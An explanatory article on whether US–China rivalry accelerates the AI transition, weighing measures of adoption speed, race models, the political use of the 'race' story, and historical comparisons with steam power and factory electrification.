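# US–China rivalry and the speed of the AI transition, compared with earlier general-purpose technologies

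## What a fast technological transition is and how its speed is measured

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a question of national power. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment to limit China's access to the hardware that AI needs. Companies in both countries have still kept releasing stronger models. Many politicians, executives and commentators believe that this rivalry makes AI arrive and spread faster than it otherwise would, and that the resulting transition is faster than any before it, including those that followed the steam engine, electricity and the computer.

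The belief that US–China rivalry is speeding up the AI transition is separate from the belief that the transition is fast by historical standards, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. AI could spread faster than any earlier technology for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) credit AI with "unprecedented adoption speed", which they attribute to the technology's usefulness, existing digital infrastructure and an interface that needs only typing or speaking. (They work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so they have an interest in the claim.) Their explanation doesn't mention foreign rivals, but they add that rapid improvement of the best models probably reinforces fast adoption, and rivalry could contribute to that improvement. It is equally possible that rivalry could shorten the transition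 from sixty years to fifty and still leave it slow by historical standards.

According to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, but technologies in general have also been spreading more quickly over time. If that is right, the newest major technology would have a good chance of setting a record for speed of adoption whether or not two great powers were competing over it.

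### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions make a poor comparison for AI because they matter only in one corner of the economy. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for the few that matter nearly everywhere. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, work from three criteria that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in the 1990s:

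- Pervasive use: the technology spreads to most sectors.
- Continuing improvement: it gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
- Further invention by users: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so the label marks a difference of degree and borderline cases are open to dispute. The label still matters for any discussion of speed. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The bulb raised output per hour while workplaces were installing it, and then growth fell back to its old rate. The dynamo went on raising output because factory owners kept finding new ways to organise production around it. A transition like the dynamo's has no obvious end, so it is hard to say how long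 it took.

Most economists who have written about it count AI as a general-purpose technology because it has uses in almost every sector, keeps improving and helps people invent other things. *AI and the Economy* (2026) holds that AI meets all three criteria. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) see "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, also meets them. Others have doubts. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes*, called the label premature, and Bresnahan himself observed in 2024 that firms had mostly adopted the AI then available where they had little need to reorganise around it.

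### Four measures of speed

"Fast" can refer to at least four different things. One is the improvement of the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Another is adoption, the first use of the technology by a person, firm or country. Then there is intensity of use, or how much an adopter does with the technology, for example in hours a week. The last is the effect on productivity, the rise in output per hour worked. (Diffusion, a word that recurs in this literature, covers both adoption and intensity of use.)

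Each stage of a technological transition needs its own kind of evidence, and a measure of one stage can't substitute for a measure of another. Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies how AI spreads, matches benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to the invention of new methods, trials with working professionals to the products built on them, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to the late stage, when organisations adapt.

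Even estimates of the same measure depend partly on which firms are surveyed. Baily and colleagues report that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026 according to the Census Bureau, while the consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which few firms are large, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large corporations.

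A technology can also be widely adopted but lightly used. Half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily, according to Gallup polling cited by Baily and colleagues. Light use limits the gain in productivity. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay which argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, cites a survey finding that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By a rough calculation, this would have raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of 25% in each hour of use.

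A technology can be fast on one measure and slow on another, as computers were. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, the quality-adjusted price of computers fell about 10,000-fold relative to consumer prices over the last four decades of the twentieth century, while the price of electricity fell tenfold over its longer history. Yet electricity spread through American industry faster. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the price gap because the price of a kilowatt-hour leaves out improvements in electric motors, but this probably doesn't change which price fell faster. One explanation Jovanovic and Rousseau offer for the slower spread of computers is that firms had a reason to wait when they expected machines to be much cheaper the next year. If the same applies to AI, a race that speeds up progress at the frontier could leave adoption unchanged or even delay some of it.

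Experts who forecast AI's effects also seem to keep the measures separate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among the experts they surveyed came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from those about how quickly AI would progress.

### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near saturation. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve. Let f be the share of possible adopters who have adopted, and t the time in years. Then

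ln(f/(1−f)) = a + bt

The ratio f/(1−f) is the number of adopters per non-adopter. Its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, where a sets the starting point and b sets the slope. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) uses the same transformation to turn the curves of competing power sources into straight lines that readers can compare by eye. The formula assumes that the yearly gain in f is roughly b × f × (1−f), so growth is slow both when there are few adopters to learn from and when few people are left to convert.

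Suppose adoption rises from 10% to 50% in ten years. The left-hand side rises from ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, to ln(1), which is zero, so b is about 2.2/10, or 0.22 per year. At 90% the left-hand side is +2.2, which takes another ten years to reach, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 20 years. While f is still tiny, b = 0.22 means adoption grows about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years. At the midpoint, it means adoption gains about 5.5 percentage points a year. Growth rates measured at different stages can therefore differ greatly even when the underlying process hasn't changed, so b is a fairer number to compare across technologies.

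Saturation need not mean 100%. In the classic application, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed corn across American states and smaller farming districts, and reduced the differences between places to three numbers: an origin (when adoption got going), a slope and a ceiling. With a ceiling K, the left-hand side becomes ln(f/(K−f)). K is hard to estimate from early data because, far below the ceiling, a technology on its way to 30% of users and one on its way to 90% can follow almost the same path. A few years of surveys can therefore give a decent estimate of the early growth rate but very little information about where adoption will stop.

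### When to start the clock

Measuring how long a technological transition took requires a starting date, and there is rarely an obvious one. The transition to electricity could be dated from Edison's light bulb in 1879, his first large power station in 1882 or the Niagara Falls plant in 1894. The choice matters even more for the computer. Appel and colleagues date the first mass-market personal computer (PC) to 1981 and say that PCs reached a majority of American homes about 20 years later. Jovanovic and Rousseau mention two earlier possible starting dates, and measuring from those to the same end point gives very different durations.

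| Starting point | Year | Years until most US homes had a PC (about 2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers predict the winner of the US presidential election | 1952 | 49 |
| Intel's first microprocessor | 1971 | 30 |
| First mass-market PC | 1981 | 20 |

AI's age also depends on the starting date. In 2026 it is about sixty years old if counted from the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, nine from the transformer (the model design behind today's chatbots) in 2017, and not quite four from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A comparison that counts the computer from 1952 and AI from 2022 makes AI look remarkably fast, mostly because of the dates chosen.

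Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, count each technology from its first mass-market product, which at least treats the PC, the internet and generative AI consistently. But this rule introduces a bias by leaving out the years of development before the product, which may be many for one technology and few for another. Jovanovic and Rousseau instead start from the year in which the technology reached 1% diffusion in the median sector, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Griliches dated the arrival of hybrid corn in a district at 10%, as Stokey (2018) notes in a lecture on the study. Using 10% instead of 1% moves the start date about 11 years later on the curve worked out above, with b at 0.22.

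The meaning of a threshold also depends on the quantity being measured. Jovanovic and Rousseau use electricity's share of factory horsepower for electrification, but the share of equipment and software in the capital stock for computing. Reaching one per cent may therefore not mark the same stage in both transitions.

### The counterfactual

Even if the dates and measures are settled and AI turns out to be fast, the claim that rivalry made it fast is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened without the foreign rival. In terms of the S-curve, rivalry might bring the start forward, steepen the slope or raise the ceiling. If it raised the slope parameter b from 0.22 to 0.275, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in 16 years instead of 20. If it only brought the start forward, adoption would come earlier but proceed at the same pace, and a comparison of slopes would miss the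 effect.

No one can observe how AI would have progressed without the US–China rivalry. Comparing the years before and after the rivalry intensified doesn't isolate its effect, because commercial competition intensified at about the same time and either could explain a speedup in late 2022. The US introduced its first broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and its popularity set off what Baily and colleagues call "intense competition for leadership" in generative AI. Much of that competition is between American companies, which would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry.

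Technical opportunity is another confounder. According to figures from Baily and colleagues, a $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price of a trillion calculations a second fell from roughly $1,160 to $20, and most of that period came before the export controls. Cheaper computing would have produced better models under almost any foreign policy. Progress may also cause rivalry, since governments compete hardest over technologies that already look promising. The two would then appear together even if rivalry contributed nothing to progress.

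It is probably harder to estimate when the best models would have appeared without the rivalry than how fast companies would have adopted AI, because there is much less theory to draw on. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) acknowledge in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economic models can explain when firms adopt an existing technology but give little insight into when the next big idea will come along.

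Researchers have separated the effects of technology and policy before, in a smaller dispute over why US patenting rose steeply in the last decades of the twentieth century. One possible cause was patent law, since legal changes around the world were correlated with US patenting. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe how Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner tested this explanation in 1998 by comparing countries. Kortum and Lerner found that the surge of the 1990s was worldwide and bore no systematic relation to which countries had changed their policies, so they concluded that technology was the cause. Trademarks provided a second check, since they also rose and patent law doesn't govern them.

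Both checks need something that the supposed cause did not affect. This is hard to find for AI, because there is one pair of leading rivals and the rest of the world uses their models. History is more varied, because the rivals change from one period to the next and some countries have had no rival.

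## Why rivalry might speed AI up, and the competing explanations

To use history to test whether rivalry speeds up AI, we need to specify how a foreign rival would change the pace. Proponents suggest several mechanisms, and critics dispute different parts of the argument.

### The case for acceleration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. One essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would decide the balance of power between states. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 of its own people. He expects automated researchers to compress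 decades of weapons development into a few years. A lead of one to three years in AI could then matter as much as the coalition's lead did, and a few months might be sufficient if AI progress became fast enough.

He also thinks China can compete, because it can make good enough chips, has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole US has, and could steal the algorithms, which American labs guard badly. He doesn't think a treaty would hold. The US and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme by one side would have changed little. In AI, one side might win outright with such a programme, and each would know that the other was tempted.

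Aschenbrenner wants the US to get far enough ahead that it can slow down when necessary. A two-year lead would let the US hold back for six months at a dangerous moment to make its systems safer, but he expects it would race on regardless if its lead were only two months. So in his view, rivalry speeds AI up most when the rivals are close.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published an official version of the argument in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. The first of its 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the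 defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The commissioners, who approved the report unanimously, reasoned that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power.

The same report puts the US ahead in AI models and calls China's success in AI mixed. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on the politics of AI, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". But a government can fear a rival that is behind if it expects the rival to catch up.

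### Four channels

The commission mainly had public money in mind as the way rivalry might speed AI up. Berg and Ho, of Epoch AI, estimated how large that spending could be in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025). The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy, and the Apollo programme cost 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculate that three years of spending at the Apollo rate could pay for a training run of roughly 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, and about two years ahead of the trend.

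However, Berg and Ho also project that American buyers of AI hardware would spend about $230 billion a year over the same period without any such project. Most of the money would be there anyway, and the government would add the power to pool it. They think merging the country's AI computing under one organisation would by itself bring scaling forward by about a year. They don't predict that a project will happen, and they warn that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time whatever the budget. Their estimate of a two-year gain also concerns only computing power. What models can do needn't advance by the same amount, and the estimate doesn't cover adoption.

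Rivalry might also speed AI up by giving politicians a reason to waive legal and planning rules. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner reports that companies were already willing to pay for enormous data centres but were struggling to find power, land and permits. He calls these obstacles "entirely self-made" and blames environmental review, utility regulation and climate commitments for turning a few years' work into a decade's. If he is right, rivalry could do more by getting rules waived than by giving politicians a reason to spend. The gain would depend on how much of the delay is legal. A waiver doesn't make turbines arrive sooner, although a priority rating could move a data centre up the queue for them.

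Fear of falling behind can speed up AI without extra money or a change in the law. A company or government that would otherwise delay a model for more testing goes ahead because it expects the other side to do the same. This channel is probably the hardest to observe, since its effect is that a delay doesn't happen. It also operates between companies in the same country, so an executive who cancels a safety delay may be worried about a domestic competitor or the rival country. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

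Finally, each side can copy the other's advances. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could convey the essentials of a leading lab's training recipe in an hour's phone call. A follower that copies skips the leader's failed experiments, and by catching up it puts pressure on the leader to advance again. But copying also makes invention less rewarding, and the natural defence is secrecy, which slows the exchange of ideas among researchers on the same side. Nor does copying depend on hostility. One of Aschenbrenner's examples is the Chinese model Yi-34B, whose design closely followed Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to build on.

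### Commerce and the race story

The main competing explanation is expected profit, and Aschenbrenner himself supplies much of the evidence for it. He writes that companies will invest heavily if they expect the returns to justify it. OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He estimates that GPT-4's computing cluster cost about $500 million, which sales on that scale would soon repay. In this part of his account, national security is mainly a possible later motive, in case commercial returns fall short.

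AI-assisted research could add to the commercial motive. Each generation of models helps engineers build the next, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think coding agents may already have started this cycle (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If so, progress at the frontier would speed up even if US–China relations stayed the same.

If commerce sets the pace, why do so many executives talk about China? Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim examined this in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper on technology companies as power brokers. Lu drew on the paper for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces companies' use of the race story from 2017 onwards:

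- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, which was questioning him about a data scandal at Facebook, that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
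- In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly describes the race as helping American AI firms win government support. Lu's article adds that the race story misdescribes China. China's government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need, and its AI Plus plan aims to spread AI applications through industry. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that talk about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into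 OpenAI.

Some people who tell the story do believe it, and Lu's article concedes that some have legitimate concerns. Several of the officials behind the 2022 export controls came from research institutes and had nothing obvious to sell. Companies with opposite interests also appeal to the same race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to help America win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that selling them would do so. Because the story can be used to support either policy, it probably explains little about which one a company prefers, but the underlying fear can still be sincere, even in someone who stands to gain. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essays came out, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have been investing according to what he believed.

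The race story can speed AI up even when the people telling it don't believe it. For example, a lobbyist might get a power plant approved early by exaggerating the Chinese threat. To show that the story has no effect on the pace, critics would need to establish that the companies would have won the same favours with another argument, such as jobs, or that the favours made little difference. Public money, at least, was small in the early years. By Lu's figures, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 request was one or two per cent of that year's total investment in AI, which Aschenbrenner put at $100 billion to $200 billion.

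### Rivalry as a brake

Rivalry might also slow AI down, because hostile governments restrict trade and scientific exchange. A model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a developer that can sell to the whole world can recover a larger development budget than one that can sell to half of it. When a country loses access to the best chips, its engineers spend years rebuilding what already exists elsewhere. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Researchers who can't share data, visit each other's labs or publish freely will also repeat each other's mistakes. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) makes the general point that science has historically thrived on international partnerships.

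These mechanisms could plausibly slow AI, but there is little direct evidence of how much they do. Some may also eventually speed it up. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own. Lu reports this as an argument for selling the chips, but it also implies that cutting China off could eventually produce a second chip industry, with more total effort and perhaps lower prices. Whether rivalry slows AI may therefore depend on whether the period considered is three years or fifteen.

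### Skills, organisations and safety

Other sceptics accept that governments may be able to speed up frontier AI development but doubt that they can speed up much else. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slow transition because there are limits to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. Workers have to learn what a better model is good for, and firms have to rearrange tasks around it.

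The limits are tighter still where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice and swamped doctors with false alarms. Problems like these emerge when people use the product, so a government that wants to beat China can't find them sooner by spending more on training runs. It could order hospitals to install the tool, but doctors who don't trust it will use it as little as they can.

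In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, which takes decades, than from dominating the newest industries. Many accounts of national rise and decline emphasize the newest industries instead. The countries that spread technologies best had what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools, professional bodies and common standards that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. In earlier work, Ding found that China was weaker at diffusion than its research output suggested.

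Rivalry could still play a role under Ding's argument, because a frightened government could train more engineers. But the results would take years, and the commission's proposed contracts and priority rating would do little for that training. The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is how quickly people have started using chatbots. Their argument holds up better for intensity of use and productivity, which still require organisations to change.

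### Models of races

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of when competition makes people hurry. The best-known model for AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to keep, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by another team is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

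Suppose all the teams know where they stand, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and keeps safety s. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff from winning. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore keep a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

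Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the expected gap between the top two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random from a fixed range, so the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n+1) of the range. Adding a fifth team narrows the gap only from a fifth of the range to a sixth, whereas doubling the enmity halves the leader's safety. If American companies would mind a Chinese victory much more than a victory by each other, China's entry would matter more by raising enmity than by adding a team. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

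The model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive. It describes the fear channel, in which teams give up precautions to improve their position. The theory of patent races, in which firms spend on research and only the first to finish gets the patent, is a better guide to effort. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1987 that both firms work harder as the gap between them closes, and that the leader works harder than the follower. In a related model from 1983, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found that even a small lead can make the follower give up if it has no way to leapfrog the leader. Having a rival may therefore do little to the pace, but it could speed up a lot if a distant rival suddenly gets close to the front. China's DeepSeek models are an obvious candidate for such a case.

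Whether the two countries could stop racing depends on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint pause. In a coordination game, each side would rather pause if the other did too, and races only because it can't trust the other to pause.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides of this dispute differ. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, a joint pause 50, and either defeat or catastrophe 0. If the rival races, racing is the better reply, because pausing means defeat. If the rival pauses, the expected value of racing alone is 100 multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe. That is more than 50 as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above 50%, pausing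 is the better reply to a pause, and the game becomes a coordination game. If a joint pause were worth 80, because both countries could later share the benefits, the threshold would be only 20%.

So most of the disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much the losing country would lose. Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but thinks defeat could be permanent, so his view is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that the situation is not an arms race, because an AI that nobody controls would be as bad for its builders as for their rivals. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, where each country's attempts to protect itself alarm the other. They think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and that an American sprint could change this. In a coordination game, belief in a race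 can be self-fulfilling, because racing becomes the sensible response if enough people in Washington and Beijing hold that belief.

### An illustration: what a fourth rival adds

A standard model of contests shows how much one more rival might matter. The numbers are an illustration and don't estimate anything about AI. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses an effort x, which costs x, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort X. It gains from more effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit:

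100(X − x)/X² = 1

Since the rivals are equal, x = X/n, and the total comes to X = 100(n − 1)/n.

| Equal rivals | Total effort | Effort of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 75 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 |

Adding a second contestant increases total effort by far the most, because a lone contestant wins with almost no effort. If three American labs are already competing, an equally strong Chinese lab raises total effort by only an eighth, from 66.7 to 75.

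A weaker newcomer adds less. When the rivals' costs per unit of effort differ, total effort becomes 100(n − 1) divided by the sum of those costs. A fourth rival whose costs are 40% higher gives 300/4.4, or about 68.2, barely more than the total without it. If its costs are 50% higher, it drops out. Export controls raise a rival's costs, so on this logic they reduce the competitive pressure that people credit with speeding AI up. Copying has the opposite effect. If it cut the fourth rival's disadvantage from 40% to 10%, total effort would rise to about 73.2.

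Changing the prize has a much larger effect. Raising it by half, to 150, raises everyone's effort by half, so the total for the three labs alone rises from 66.7 to 100. Cutting every lab's costs by a fifth, perhaps by waiving planning rules, raises total effort by a quarter. Rivalry therefore matters most where there was no competition before, or where the state responds to the rival by raising the prize or lowering costs. Several strong American AI labs were already competing with each other, so most of any effect would have to come through the government.

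The model omits a good deal:

- It has no link between effort and progress. If returns diminish, an eighth more effort makes research less than an eighth faster.
- It adds up effort as though none of it were duplicated. Each lab does less when a fourth joins, so if the frontier depends on the best-funded lab, an extra rival could even slow it.
- The prize is fixed and goes to one winner, while in a growing market several companies can do well.
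- Chips and power are unlimited. If everyone is already waiting for electricity, a larger prize may only raise its price.
- Nobody can pause, and nothing can go catastrophically wrong.
- It covers only the competition to develop the technology. Hospitals, law firms and factories, which decide how fast AI spreads, don't appear in it.

### What each view predicts

The four views overlap. Someone could believe that rivalry speeds up frontier AI development but makes no difference to the use of AI in hospitals. The views still lead to different expectations about the past.

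| View | At the frontier | In adoption and productivity | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry accelerates | Spending and speed rise above trend when a foreign threat appears, most of all when the rival is close, and fall when it fades | Faster where the state buys the technology or removes barriers to its use | Equal speed in countries or periods without a serious rival |
| Commerce sets the pace | Investment follows expected revenue and technical progress | Prices and usefulness decide | A jump in speed that follows a foreign threat, with no change in prices or commercial prospects |
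| Rivalry slows | Costs rise and teams duplicate work | Slower spread across hostile borders, faster in open periods | Progress that holds up or quickens after countries cut each other off |
| Diffusion has its own limits | Governments may succeed in hurrying it | Decades, with countries that have broad technical skills ahead | Rivalry followed by fast, productive use across a whole economy |

The first two views are the hardest to tell apart in the present. They are easier to separate in past cases where a technology spread mainly for profit or where a state funded one mainly out of fear. Milner and Solstad's data on two centuries of technology adoption also help, because the intensity of international competition varied while many countries were adopting the same inventions.

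## Steam and electricity, 1770–1930

Steam and electricity spread mainly because private owners expected to make money from them, so they give some idea of how long a general-purpose technology takes when no government is trying to get ahead of a rival. Both took decades to have much effect on productivity. Steam was slow because the engines were expensive to run until the mid-nineteenth century. Electric motors worked well within a few years of the first power stations, but manufacturers took about forty years to reorganise their factories around them.

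### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water power in Britain until about 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives totals of 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and about two million in 1870. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills accounted for almost half of steam power, and farms hardly used it.

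The main obstacle to steam power was cost. Earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that Watt's did with 12.5. The next big saving, to about 5 pounds, came from high-pressure steam, which needed better boilers and didn't pay in textile mills until the 1840s. Steam power cost a typical Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

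Steam had little effect on the economy before 1830 because so little steam power was in use. Crafts, an economic historian, estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then adding the savings from cheaper steam power. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year both between 1800 and 1830 and between 1870 and 1910. In the first period, engines accounted for 0.4% of national income, so this growth added 0.02 percentage points a year. In the second, their share was 2.2% and the contribution was 0.09 points.

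| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

These figures leave out benefits to people other than the owners of engines and railways, such as gains from larger industrial cities. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850 and may have been substantial later, so including them would make steam's effect look even more delayed. The figures also don't account for the other investments people would have made without steam. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

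Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, but Crafts's figures show no sign that this rivalry sped up the progress of steam power. Steam power became no cheaper in the textile districts between 1800 and 1830. Engineers made progress with high-pressure engines in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that saving it was worth the effort. This is only weak evidence against an effect of rivalry, because Britain was at peace for half of the years from 1800 to 1830, but it fits the view that commerce determined the pace of progress.

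### Electricity reaches the factory

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in 1882. According to *Electric Light and Power* (Gould 1946), it was the first plant to produce and distribute electricity commercially. A factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883, and in 1885 Frank Sprague introduced reliable motors of more than one horsepower. Westinghouse began selling Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor in 1892, and factories near Niagara Falls could buy cheap hydroelectric power from 1895. The main components were on sale within 13 years of Pearl Street's opening.

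The shares of electric power in the table below come from Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which also contains the data on output per hour. The figures for purchased power come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machines | Share of electric motor capacity run on purchased power | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
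|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | – | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 72% |

Electricity provided more than half of factory power by 1919, but output per hour had grown more slowly in the previous decade than in any of the three before it. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds the same break in total factor productivity, which is output relative to capital and labour combined. In manufacturing, this measure had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

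Horsepower is an imperfect measure of electrification. To do the same work, a factory that gave each machine its own motor often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of one that ran many machines from a shared motor. Part of the rise from 53% to 78% therefore probably reflects a change in how factories used electricity. But steam engines and other direct sources of power also declined in absolute terms, from 13.8 million horsepower in 1919 to 9.3 million in 1929.

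### From one motor to many

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs this change from engineers' accounts of the time. In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines used for consecutive steps of production could be far apart, because their positions depended on the shafts.

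Manufacturers first used electricity to replace the engine and left the rest of the factory, including its layout, unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts and shafts. This made sense where a river could generate cheap power some distance away, or where a workshop was too small for an efficient steam engine. *How They Won the Market*, ETHW's history of electric motors, points out that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs and had to offer something steam couldn't easily do.

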